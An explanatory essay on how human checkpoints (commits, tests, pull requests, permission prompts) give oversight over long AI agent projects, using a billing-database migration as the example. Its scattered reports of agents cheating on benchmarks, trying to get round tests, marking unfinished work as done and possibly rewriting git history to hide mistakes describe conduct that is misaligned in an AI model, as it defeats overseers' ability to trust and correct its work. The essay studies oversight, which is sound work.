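# Human checkpoints in long AI agent projects: control and autonomy

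## Long agent projects and the points at which people check them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. On a software project, an agent reads files, writes code, runs it, checks the result and repeats, for hours or days if necessary. The people who set the goal rarely watch all of this. They review the work at checkpoints, which are points where it stops or leaves a record so that someone can inspect, accept, redirect or undo it.

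Most kinds of checkpoint are older than agents. Programmers have long saved their work in stages and reviewed one another's changes, and companies have applied these practices to agents with little modification. *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a codebase where agents plan, write code and review changes while people "set the goals and review output". The role of checkpoints in such an arrangement is open to dispute, because a saved state or test that lets a person catch a mistake can also let an agent continue without human involvement.

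### Agents, harnesses and context windows

A large language model takes in text and outputs text. To open a file, it has to output a request that another program, called the harness, carries out. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists among the harness's parts the tools, the memory, the checks on the model's output, the limits on what the model may access, and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. The paper calls the model "stateless", meaning that it keeps nothing between calls. Each time round the loop, the harness therefore sends the model the goal, the history so far and the result of the last action, and the model produces its next step from that text.

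The context window limits how much text the harness can send. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response", and the response itself counts towards the limit. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for a model from September 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000, more text than *War and Peace*.

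A long project still uses up the context window, since every file the agent reads and every error message it gets goes into it. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote "largely autonomously" over 11 days. The job took dozens of agents and roughly 6 billion output tokens, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). That would fill a window the size of GPT-6 Astra's more than 5,000 times. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of where the project stood. The agents succeeded after the researchers moved them to a platform with a shared graph, which linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on and showed which pieces were ready for work.

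Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the information in its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. This starts before the context window is full. It happens partly because these models are transformers, which relate every token to every other. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² such pairs, so doubling the text quadruples the pairs and spreads the model's attention more thinly. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. The decline is gradual, but Anthropic reckons that work lasting from tens of minutes to several hours already needs special techniques, and its first example is the migration of a large codebase.

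In one technique, compaction, the model summarises the history when the context window is nearly full, and the harness starts a new window from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops old tool output, and the agent also gets back the five files it opened most recently. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed, a detail that would stop an agent from trying the same fix again. To address this, OpenAI had the model keep notes from one window to the next and left the earlier windows searchable.

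A more drastic technique is the reset, which starts a new agent with an empty context window and a handoff file. An engineer at Anthropic who built harnesses for long coding runs found resets essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. The next model, Opus 4.5, mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets.

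All these techniques move the project's state out of the model and into files. The agent needs those files to continue working, and a person can open them too.

### What human teams used before agents

Human teams had a milder form of the same problem, since people forget things and change jobs. They also had a problem of trust, because the person who wrote the code was seldom the best judge of whether it worked.

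A **commit** is a saved state of a project's files, with a note of what changed. Commits are meant to let the team undo mistakes by returning to an earlier state, and to leave a history that others can follow.

An **acceptance test** is a check that decides whether a piece of work counts as done. It is set before the work begins, before a deadline gives anyone a reason to judge the work generously. Scrum, a method for running software teams in short periods called sprints, has a broader version, which *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) calls the Definition of Done. This is a formal description of the quality that the product must reach. A team may not release an item that falls short, or even show it at the end of the sprint, and the item goes back on the list of things to do.

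A **pull request** is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before they are merged into the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests* says its purpose is to catch bugs before they reach the main branch and to record what changed and why. Colleagues comment on individual lines while automated tests run, and a project can block the merge until the required reviews and checks are complete.

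A **sprint review** is a meeting at the end of a sprint, which lasts a month at most, where the team shows its results to stakeholders and they work out together what to do next. Its purpose was to find out whether the team was building the right thing while changing course was still easy. The review gives less control than it seems to. Schwaber and Sutherland write that it "should never be considered a gate to releasing value", and a team may deliver work before the meeting if the work meets the Definition of Done. Only the Product Owner, who is accountable for the product's value, can cancel a sprint.

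Schwaber and Sutherland say that Scrum's short cycles serve "to optimize predictability and to control risk". Human teams had little reason to distinguish these aims, because the people who did the work could also object to it. When an agent does the work, objecting to it falls to someone else, so it matters which aim a checkpoint serves.

### A billing service moves to a new database

Suppose a company wants to move its billing service, the program that charges customers, from the old database that holds its invoices and payments to a new one. The move would take an experienced engineer 16 working hours. The company gives the job to an agent and asks the engineer to supervise it.

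Agents now do jobs of this kind routinely. OpenAI tests its models on a private set of database migrations, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 42.7 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that those models helped its engineers through "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". The 16 hours are the time the job would take a person. Researchers also use human time to state an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. The agent itself may take much less time.

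The agent has to set up tables in the new database, write a script that copies the records across, and rewrite the billing code to match. It does all this on test copies, where mistakes only cause delays. Then it switches the live service over and deletes the old database. An error in the switch can charge thousands of customers twice, and the old database can't be recovered without a backup.

| Hour of the job | What the agent does | Checkpoint | Who looks |
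|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the code and proposes an order of work | Plan approval; the acceptance test is that every customer's balance must match in both databases, to the cent | The engineer |
| 3, 7 and 12 | Finishes the tables, the copying script and the billing code | A commit after each stage | Possibly nobody |
| 13 | Tries to report that the work is done | Completion gate: the harness keeps the agent from finishing until the acceptance test has run | The harness |
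| 14 | Proposes its changes for the main code | Pull request | The engineer, an automated reviewer (a separate model that approves or rejects the work), or both |
| 15 | Asks to switch the live service over | Permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action | The engineer |
| 16 | Asks to delete the old database | Permission prompt | The engineer |
| End of the sprint | Has finished | Sprint review | The engineer, the finance department, the Product Owner |

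The engineer can also interrupt at any other time, and the agent can stop to ask a question. An intervention is any human message or action that redirects, corrects or stops the agent during the job, whether or not a checkpoint prompted it.

### Two functions, and a test to tell them apart

A checkpoint can help an agent do more by making it more likely to succeed or able to finish longer work. It can also give people control if they can notice something unwanted at that point and their refusal takes effect.

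Control requires that the engineer can both notice a problem and refuse the step that causes it, and it is easy to have one without the other. Suppose the engineer opens the pull request at hour 14 and sees that the copying script rounds some foreign invoices wrongly, but the company has set its system to merge any change that passes the tests. The change has already been merged by the time the engineer objects. At hour 16, the engineer may be able to refuse but have no way to notice the problem, because the prompt shows only one line of code with a database's name in it. The screen doesn't show that the finance department still draws its tax reports from that database.

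If the agent breaks the billing code at hour 9, it can go back to the commit from hour 7 and start that stage again, which may well rescue the job. But nobody has read the commit, so it gives no one any oversight at the time. It may provide some later. If a customer complains in a month, someone can search the history for the change that caused the error and reverse it, though the company will already have sent out the wrong bills.

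It helps to reserve the term *human checkpoint* for a checkpoint at which a person reviews the work and can refuse to let it proceed. A pull request, for example, is a human checkpoint if an engineer reads it and can block the merge, but only a checkpoint if an automated reviewer approves it with no engineer involved.

A simple way to find out what the person contributes is to remove them, keep the project's structure the same, and see what gets worse. Removing the engineer from the commit at hour 7 makes nothing worse. Without the engineer at hour 1, the agent still has a plan, which may be most of what it needed, but nobody tells it that finance closes the books on the 30th and that the switch has to wait. That could make the job fail. Without the engineer at hour 16, the agent deletes the database a little sooner. The engineer would have approved the deletion on most days, so the success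 rate hardly changes, but nobody is there to refuse it on the day when it matters. A score for finished tasks won't show that loss until such a day comes.

AI companies already run versions of this test, though seldom cleanly. Martin reports that two months after the first Fermat proof, 1,000 agents reproduced it in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. The agents were organized much like a human team. Each worked on its own branch and submitted changes to the main branch by merge request (another name for a pull request), and an automatic grader checked the changes. Besides having no researcher, this run used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first run had proved. The proof was also in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a human reader had little left to catch. Billing has no such checker, and every balance can match to the cent while the new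 code sends invoices to the wrong addresses. The Fermat agents also worked under restrictions. They had no internet access, and a classifier examined each command and edit before it took effect, roughly where a permission prompt would otherwise have appeared.

It is also hard to remove a person completely. The engineer at Anthropic built a harness that turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a working application with no human intervention during the run. One agent writes the specification, and a second builds the application in sprints, agreeing beforehand with a third on what counts as "done". The third agent then grades the result. The grader was lenient at first, so the engineer spent several rounds reading its logs, finding verdicts to disagree with and rewriting its instructions. The harness therefore still relied on some of the engineer's judgement, even though nobody intervened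 during the run. This can improve the work considerably, but it gives nobody a chance to refuse a particular result, and it covers only the faults that the engineer had come across.

People interpret the same commits, tests and prompts in two main ways. Some see checkpoints mainly as a means of control, because they keep people able to notice, refuse, stop and reverse what agents do. In this view, any help they give the agent is secondary. Others see checkpoints mainly as a way to extend autonomy, because they let agents finish longer work with less human direction, and expect companies to remove the person once the work succeeds without one.

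## How errors build up over a long run, and how often to check

The engineer who supervises the billing move has to decide how often to check the agent's work. Frequent checks reduce the time the agent saves, but with only one check at the end, the engineer may discover that two days of work rest on a mistake from the first morning. The best interval depends on how fast errors build up. Researchers have studied this mainly by giving agents tasks of different lengths and counting how many they complete.

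### Success rates on longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devised the usual measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, the shortest of which take a person a second and the longest 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then ran each agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

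probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). Over those six years it doubled about every seven months. The tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time.

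During 2026, agents came close to the limit of what METR's test could measure. Cotra (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above that length as unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was hard to measure for a different reason, because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

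METR published its latest evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The same models still did worse than people on work that needs judgement and has no checkable answer.

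Figures from inside the AI companies are much lower. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents used within the company finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data. Naam attributes the difference to real work being messier than a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar but smaller effect, with agents doing worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of equal length. Work on a billing service that nobody has fully documented would count as messy.

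*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on projects longer than a work week. It gave agents 20 tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or rewriting Kubernetes (a large system for running software across many machines) in another programming language. The agents had 2 to 10 hours of clock time. Most tasks came with tests that the agent could run as it worked, but a stricter hidden set decided the score. Thirteen combinations of model and harness tried every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, and no combination passed more than 30 per cent. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

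Desai and colleagues also classified 526 of the failures. In 42 per cent the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31 per cent it ran out of time. All but two showed some weakness in how the agent had tested its own work, so a better test along the way could plausibly have exposed the fault before submission.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained METR's early results with a single number for each agent. In this model the agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length *T* is

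2^(−*T*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a half-life of 8 hours completes an 8-hour task half the time. The 16-hour billing move amounts to two such tasks in a row, and the agent has to get through both, so it succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Ord's reasoning is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole.

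Under the model, the same agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 2.6 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to seven minutes.

The example's half-life of eight hours may look too short for an agent of late 2026 because METR's times come from people who are new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. If our engineer knows the billing service well, the 16-hour job might take an outsider 80 hours. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours, about a work week, would then complete it 25 per cent of the time, as in the example.

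### Dividing the job into stages

Suppose the company divides the move into eight two-hour stages. The agent gets each stage right with probability *p* = 2^(−2/8), or 0.841, and gets all eight right with probability 0.841⁸. This is 25 per cent again, so dividing the job does not by itself improve the agent's chance of success.

The job takes less work if a person or program checks each stage and the agent redoes the bad ones. If the check is perfect and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts per stage on average. Here that is 1.19, and the whole job takes about 19 hours. If the company checks only at the end, one run in four succeeds, so it should expect to need four complete runs, or 64 hours.

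Real checks miss things. Let *d* be the share of bad stages that a check catches, and assume that it never rejects a good one. Of all the attempts at a stage, a fraction *p* are right and pass, and a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) are wrong and pass anyway. The probability that an accepted stage is right is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

and the project succeeds if this happens eight times.

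| Share of bad stages caught (*d*) | Project succeeds | Expected work, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 17.4 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 18.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 19.0 |

An engineer who approves nearly everything at the end of a long day may be close to the reviewer in the second row. Eight approvals then raise the chance of success by three percentage points. Worse, the project looks efficient because the agent rarely has to redo anything, so a manager who compared only the hours would prefer the careless reviewer to the perfect one.

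### Where the calculation fails

The table treats every stage, and every attempt at a stage, as independent and equally likely to succeed. This assumes a constant risk of failure. Ord dropped that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve has an extra parameter, *k*, for how the risk changes over time. The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is lower. Hamilton's estimates of *k* cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people.

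With *k* at 0.6 and the same 8-hour horizon, the agent completes the 16-hour job 35 per cent of the time instead of 25, but a two-hour job only 74 per cent of the time instead of 84. This would be a disadvantage of stages if the harness starts a new agent for each one, since every new agent would begin at the riskiest point. Without checks, eight new agents working on two-hour stages would all succeed only 9 per cent of the time.

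However, METR's data can't show that the risk falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that tasks of unequal difficulty can produce the same curve. If some tasks are easy and others hard, each with its own constant risk, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones. The average curve then flattens even though the risk never changes during any single task. The same curve could also appear if the risk rises during a task.

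Zhao also tested whether the length of a task affects accuracy on its opening steps. In four experiments with two open models, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. This is a reason to give an agent one short stage at a time, whereas a falling risk of error would favor longer stages. The task was artificial, so the result may not hold for work such as a database migration, but a company could run the same comparison on its own work.

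Repeating a stage may not help either. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks close to its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Zhao cites a count in which 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. If the billing agent gets wrong how the old database stores refunds, it will probably make the same mistake on the next attempt. The 19-hour and 64-hour figures are both too optimistic for such a job, which may never finish unless someone changes the instructions. An automated reviewer built on the same model may also make the mistake and approve the result.

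Some mistakes also cause others. If the tables from the first stage have the wrong structure and nobody notices until the sixth, the agent has to redo all the work that depends on them. Long runs can also become repetitive. Desai and colleagues found one agent that made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code runs with the least repetition of this kind passed 41.9 per cent of the time, and those with the most passed 3.2 per cent. Harder tasks probably cause some of the repetition, so the figures don't prove that repetition causes failure, but a harness can detect repetition with little compute and stop the run.

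Some agents recover from their mistakes, which the half-life model ignores because it treats every failure as final. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that GPT-4 got stuck repeating failed actions in 12 of 31, while o1, a later model, did so in 2 of 32. An agent that notices its own mistake at hour 5 and fixes it at hour 6 doesn't need a human check in between.

The hardest faults to fit into the table are those that no single stage contains. The database tables, the copying script and the billing code may each pass review, but the monthly invoice run may still take 30 hours when all three work together on real data. *d* is zero for such a fault at every stage, however careful the reviewer is. Only a test of the whole system can catch it, and a completion gate can at least make sure the agent runs one.

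### How far apart to put the checks

Engineers faced a similar question when running long computations on machines that sometimes crashed. Saving the computation's state took time, but a crash destroyed all the work done since the last save. In 1974 John Young published a formula for the best interval between saves. The formula applies to agents only by analogy, but it is useful because it shows what a schedule looks like when its only aim is to waste as little work as possible.

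Let *s* be the interval, *c* the cost of a check and *M* the mean time to failure. Checks cost *c*/*s* for every hour of work. Failures come once every *M* hours and on average destroy half an interval, which costs *s*/(2*M*) per hour. Lengthening the interval reduces the first cost and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

*s* = √(2*cM*)

With a half-life of 8 hours, *M* is 8 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or 11.5 hours. If a check takes 15 minutes, the best interval is 2.4 hours.

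The analogy is weakest in how it treats failure. A crashed computer stops at once, but an agent that has made a mistake usually carries on until a check finds it, so it wastes the whole interval rather than half of it. Correcting for this gives an interval of √(*cM*), or 1.7 hours. The difference hardly matters in practice, because switching from one interval to the other changes the billing job's total time by only about half an hour.

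How the interval changes as agents improve matters more. A fourfold increase in half-life doubles it, from 2.4 hours to 4.8. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will quadruple about every seven months, and a company that followed the formula would halve the number of checks per job each time. Cheaper agents also lengthen the interval. The formula assumes that an hour of checking and an hour of lost work cost the same. If the agent's hour costs a tenth as much as the engineer's, a 15-minute check costs as much as two and a half hours of the agent's work, and the best interval rises to 7.6 hours, even though the agent could waste most of a day before the engineer checks it.

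The formula also applies when the checker is not a person. If an automated test that catches the same faults in 15 seconds replaces the engineer, the interval falls to 19 minutes. The project then has far more checks than before, none of them done by people, and by this measure the company has lost nothing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, suggests a limit to how finely the work is worth dividing, since 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models.

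### A schedule based on possible harm

If the purpose is control, the engineer has to ask what the agent could do before the next check and whether the company could fix it, neither of which can be judged from the agent's average error rate.

Suppose the new billing service charges 500 customers an hour once it is live, and the company's staff can correct at most 1,000 wrong charges by hand. Someone then has to check the charges within two hours of the switch. That limit is the harm the company can accept divided by the fastest rate at which the agent could cause it, and it stays the same whether the agent's half-life is 8 hours or 800. If nobody can reverse an action, such as deleting the old database without a backup, someone has to check before the agent takes it.

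On the billing job, the two schedules put checks at almost entirely different times. Checking every 2.4 hours puts six checks in the first 14.4 hours, all while the agent is working on test copies, where a mistake only causes delay. The switch at hour 15 and the deletion at hour 16 both happen before the next check, at hour 16.8. A schedule set for control could leave the agent alone for most of the first 14 hours, provided the agent has no access to the live system, and would then stop it twice in two hours.

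For common and correctable mistakes, a company should multiply each possible harm by its probability, so the error rate still matters. But the probabilities relevant to the deletion are small, and the available data barely constrain them. Ord points out that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the results about equally well, yet their estimates of the 99 per cent horizon differ by a factor of twenty. METR doesn't report that horizon, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

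An average also mixes failures that call for different responses. Desai and colleagues found that in 10.2 per cent of runs the agent submitted work containing a clear attempt to get round the tests. The rate was 26 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers' defences caught all 132 cases, so each counted as a failed run, as an ordinary bug would. The difference doesn't affect how much work the company should plan to repeat, but it matters when deciding whether the agent may delete a database unsupervised, because an agent that works around tests may also work around other checks.

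The gap between the schedules widens as agents improve. With a half-life of 32 hours, the efficient schedule has three checks instead of six, at hours 4.8, 9.6 and 14.4. Without checks, the agent would complete the whole job only 71 per cent of the time. The switch and the deletion still need the same two approvals. If the agent's better record leads the company to give it access to the live database from the start, the company will need more checks to keep control, even though the formula gives fewer.

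## Commits and staged work: states an agent can return to

Commits let the billing agent go back to an earlier stage after a mistake. On long projects, a new agent with an empty context window can also read them to find out what earlier agents did, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have organised long runs around this second use.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a harness for projects that outlast one context window. The first session has its own prompt and prepares the project for later sessions. It writes a progress file, a script that starts the application, and a list of features, each with a test and initially marked as not passing. It also makes the first commit in git, which most software teams use to store commits.

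Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, set out what each later session does:

1. Read the progress file and the commit history.
2. Start the application and run a quick test to confirm that it still works.
3. Choose one feature that hasn't passed.
4. Build it, then try it in a browser as a user would.
5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
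6. If any features remain, stop, so that the harness can start a new session with an empty context window.

Most of these parts exist because of a particular failure. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, leaving broken code with no explanation, so the harness limits each session to one feature and ends it with a commit. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* reports that later agents looked at a partly built application and declared the project finished, so the harness includes a feature list that shows what is missing. It also includes a browser test because agents marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

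Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models overwrote JSON files less often than ordinary text notes. The models could still overwrite the list, and the agent that built a feature also decided whether to mark it as passing. Wilson mentions that the first session could list hundreds of features, and that all the later sessions had to carry out any poor design decision it made.

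None of the six steps involves a person. Someone who opens the project in the morning can read its whole history, but the run doesn't wait for them, so these checkpoints aren't human checkpoints.

### The three-agent harness of 2026

Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, built the harness with separate agents to plan, build and grade an application. It replaces the fixed feature list with an agreement before each sprint. The planner leaves technical detail out of the specification because an early mistake there would spread to everything built on it. The generator proposes what it will build in the next sprint and how to verify the result, and the evaluator objects until the two agree. One such agreement, for the game maker described below, had 27 criteria.

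Rajasekaran asked this harness and a single agent, both running Opus 4.5, for a program that makes retro video games. The harness's planner turned the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints. The harness run took about six hours and $200, more than 20 times the cost of the single agent. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the keyboard. Rajasekaran could play the game the harness produced, though a wall too high to jump soon blocked the way. Anthropic presents this as a demonstration. The harness also had an evaluator and a much larger budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stages contributed.

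When Opus 4.6 arrived, Rajasekaran tried to simplify the harness. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse and left it unclear which part had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing them one at a time. Rajasekaran removed the sprints, and the new model built a music production program in one continuous stretch of more than two hours, within a run that took about four hours and cost $124. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator built a less ambitious application. The evaluator also stayed, but it now graded the work after the whole build instead of after every sprint. It still found serious gaps, such as a record button that didn't record.

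Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes from such changes that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. The sprints were therefore capability scaffolding, a structure that lets a model complete work it would otherwise fail at. Rajasekaran judged each part of the harness by its effect on the finished application, and by that measure removing the sprints did little harm.

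Removing the stages also cut the number of natural stopping points during the build from ten to none. Nobody counted this as a loss, because nobody had been checking the work at those points. A company that did check it there would have a reason to keep them however skilled the model was. Prabaker says a pause for inspection is easy to add, since the harness can halt the loop until a person replies.

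Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to ask what the harness can stop doing and to set its boundaries carefully. A better model is a good reason to follow the first piece of advice, but it doesn't by itself justify loosening a rule about which databases the agent may delete.

### Long Codex runs at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried staged work on a larger scale with Codex, its coding agent. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team of three engineers, later seven, built in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex produced about a million lines in some 1,500 pull requests. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, many of them while the engineers slept. In internal evaluations, OpenAI has observed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older model, working on one task for more than 24 hours.

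The engineers broke large goals into smaller blocks of design, coding, testing and review. For complex work, the repository (the folder whose history git records) holds an execution plan with logs of progress and decisions, and Codex commits the plan and logs along with the code. The team also moved design discussions from chat threads into the repository so that agents could read them. As a result, a person can learn more from the history than from the code alone.

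People on the team may review a pull request but don't have to, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can read. Being able to undo changes has replaced most of the team's advance checks. That may be sensible for an internal product with a few hundred users, but on the billing service, a faulty change could charge customers before anyone corrected it.

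The arrangement also let the code deteriorate. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences as rules and had background agents look for violations and propose repairs. Most of those repairs can be reviewed by a person in less than a minute and are merged automatically. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design of such a codebase will stay coherent over years.

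### What happens to the code from stage to stage

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this deterioration on 36 problems with 196 stages in total. Agents had to extend their own code at each stage. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages and more complex kinds of search, so an agent that designed its code only for Python has to rewrite much of it. The agent never sees the tests or the next requirement.

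None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8 per cent of stages. Without the tests from earlier stages, it passed 28.1 per cent, so about half of the stages that passed their own tests failed a test from an earlier stage.

The researchers also measured "structural erosion", the tendency of a program's logic to pile up in a few large functions. They gave each function *f* a mass:

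mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

SLOC is the number of lines of code, and CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through the function, which rises by one with each extra branch. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a CC of 40, and ten 25-line functions with a CC of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 400 and the small ones total 200, so erosion is 67 per cent.

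Erosion averaged 68 per cent in the agents' code, compared with 34 per cent across 473 repositories written largely by people. It rose over time in 77 per cent of the agents' runs and 53 per cent of the repositories. In one run, Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240. The comparison with the repositories is somewhat unfair to the agents, because each of their stages added a new feature, while a commit in a mature project may change only a few lines.

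Telling agents to avoid bad habits lowered erosion by 34 to 58 per cent in three models, but the code from two of them still got worse as the stages went on. GPT 5.5 also passed fewer stages with these instructions, 9.2 per cent instead of 14.8.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) found a similar problem in software that people had started. Its benchmark groups the real history of seven projects into 98 milestones. Models that score above 80 per cent on isolated tasks scored at most 38 per cent when they had to keep building on their own work. They kept adding features at a steady rate but broke old ones faster than they could repair them.

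These results can't show how much of the drop came from the agents' earlier code, since the later tasks may have been harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two by giving agents each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own. Across 1,996 pairs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own code. If all earlier tests also had to pass, their success rate fell from 33.6 to 19.6 per cent.

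Most of the damage came from faults that earlier sessions had left behind. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent's own code failed an earlier test before the new task began, and only 1.9 per cent of those cases ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well starting from their own code (56.6 per cent) as from the developers' (54.3 per cent). A commit is therefore worth continuing from or returning to only if its code works. The agents in this study couldn't see the tests, so they couldn't directly tell that their starting code was broken. A harness that commits whenever the agent's own test passes will also save some broken states.

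Pan and colleagues found no sign that an agent's large or complicated changes made the next task harder, which seems to conflict with the worry about erosion. But their sequences had only three tasks, and half of the developers' original changes touched 17 lines or fewer, so erosion may take longer to cause harm. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

The two kinds of decay leave different work for a person. Software can detect a broken feature if somebody has written a test for it. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (2026) describes a system from August 2026 that gives each new agent a set of executable checks along with the code. An overgrown function can pass every test, but an engineer reading the changes would probably notice it. Part of that review can also be automated, and Lopopolo's team has a program that enforces limits on file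 size.

### What an overseer can learn from the history

Git can show exactly which lines changed between any two commits. The engineer on the billing move can read the 40 lines that calculate tax without rereading the whole service. This works only while the changes stay small and few. Lopopolo's figures come to nearly 700 lines of growth per pull request and more than 2,300 lines per engineer per day, which hardly anyone could review carefully. At Anthropic, merges per day grew more than tenfold, until the system that stores the code became the company's biggest development bottleneck.

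The history also puts changes in order, so an engineer can find the source of a fault without reading everything. If a test passes on last month's code and fails on today's, the engineer runs it on the commit halfway between, then halfway through whichever half introduced the fault, and so on. Each test halves the number of changes that could be responsible, so 11 tests are enough to find one bad change among 1,500. An agent can do this search as well as a person can. The search can only start once somebody has noticed the fault, and it needs a test that detects the fault reliably.

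Once the engineer has found the faulty change, they can reverse it with a new commit and keep the rest of the work. This gets harder with time, because later changes may rely on it. Git also lets users rewrite history, so an agent with enough access could remove the record of its own mistake. Companies can prevent this by protecting the main branch.

The commit history records little about why the agent did something. The agent writes each commit message, usually after the work, and may never commit failed attempts. Prabaker recommends reading the full record of a run, including every tool call and result, because a summary can describe a symptom but leave out the observation that made a wrong action seem reasonable. A decision log helps, but it is also the agent's own account.

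Git also records only the files in the repository. If the agent sends an email, changes a setting at a cloud provider or deletes rows from a database, the commit history may look the same as before.

### What a rollback can't restore

Suppose the engineer has postponed deleting the old billing database. At hour 18, three hours after the switch, they discover that the new code adds tax twice to foreign invoices. Git can restore the old code within seconds, but the service has already charged 1,500 customers and recorded the charges only in the new database. The old code reads the old database, where those customers still appear not to have paid, so it may charge them all again.

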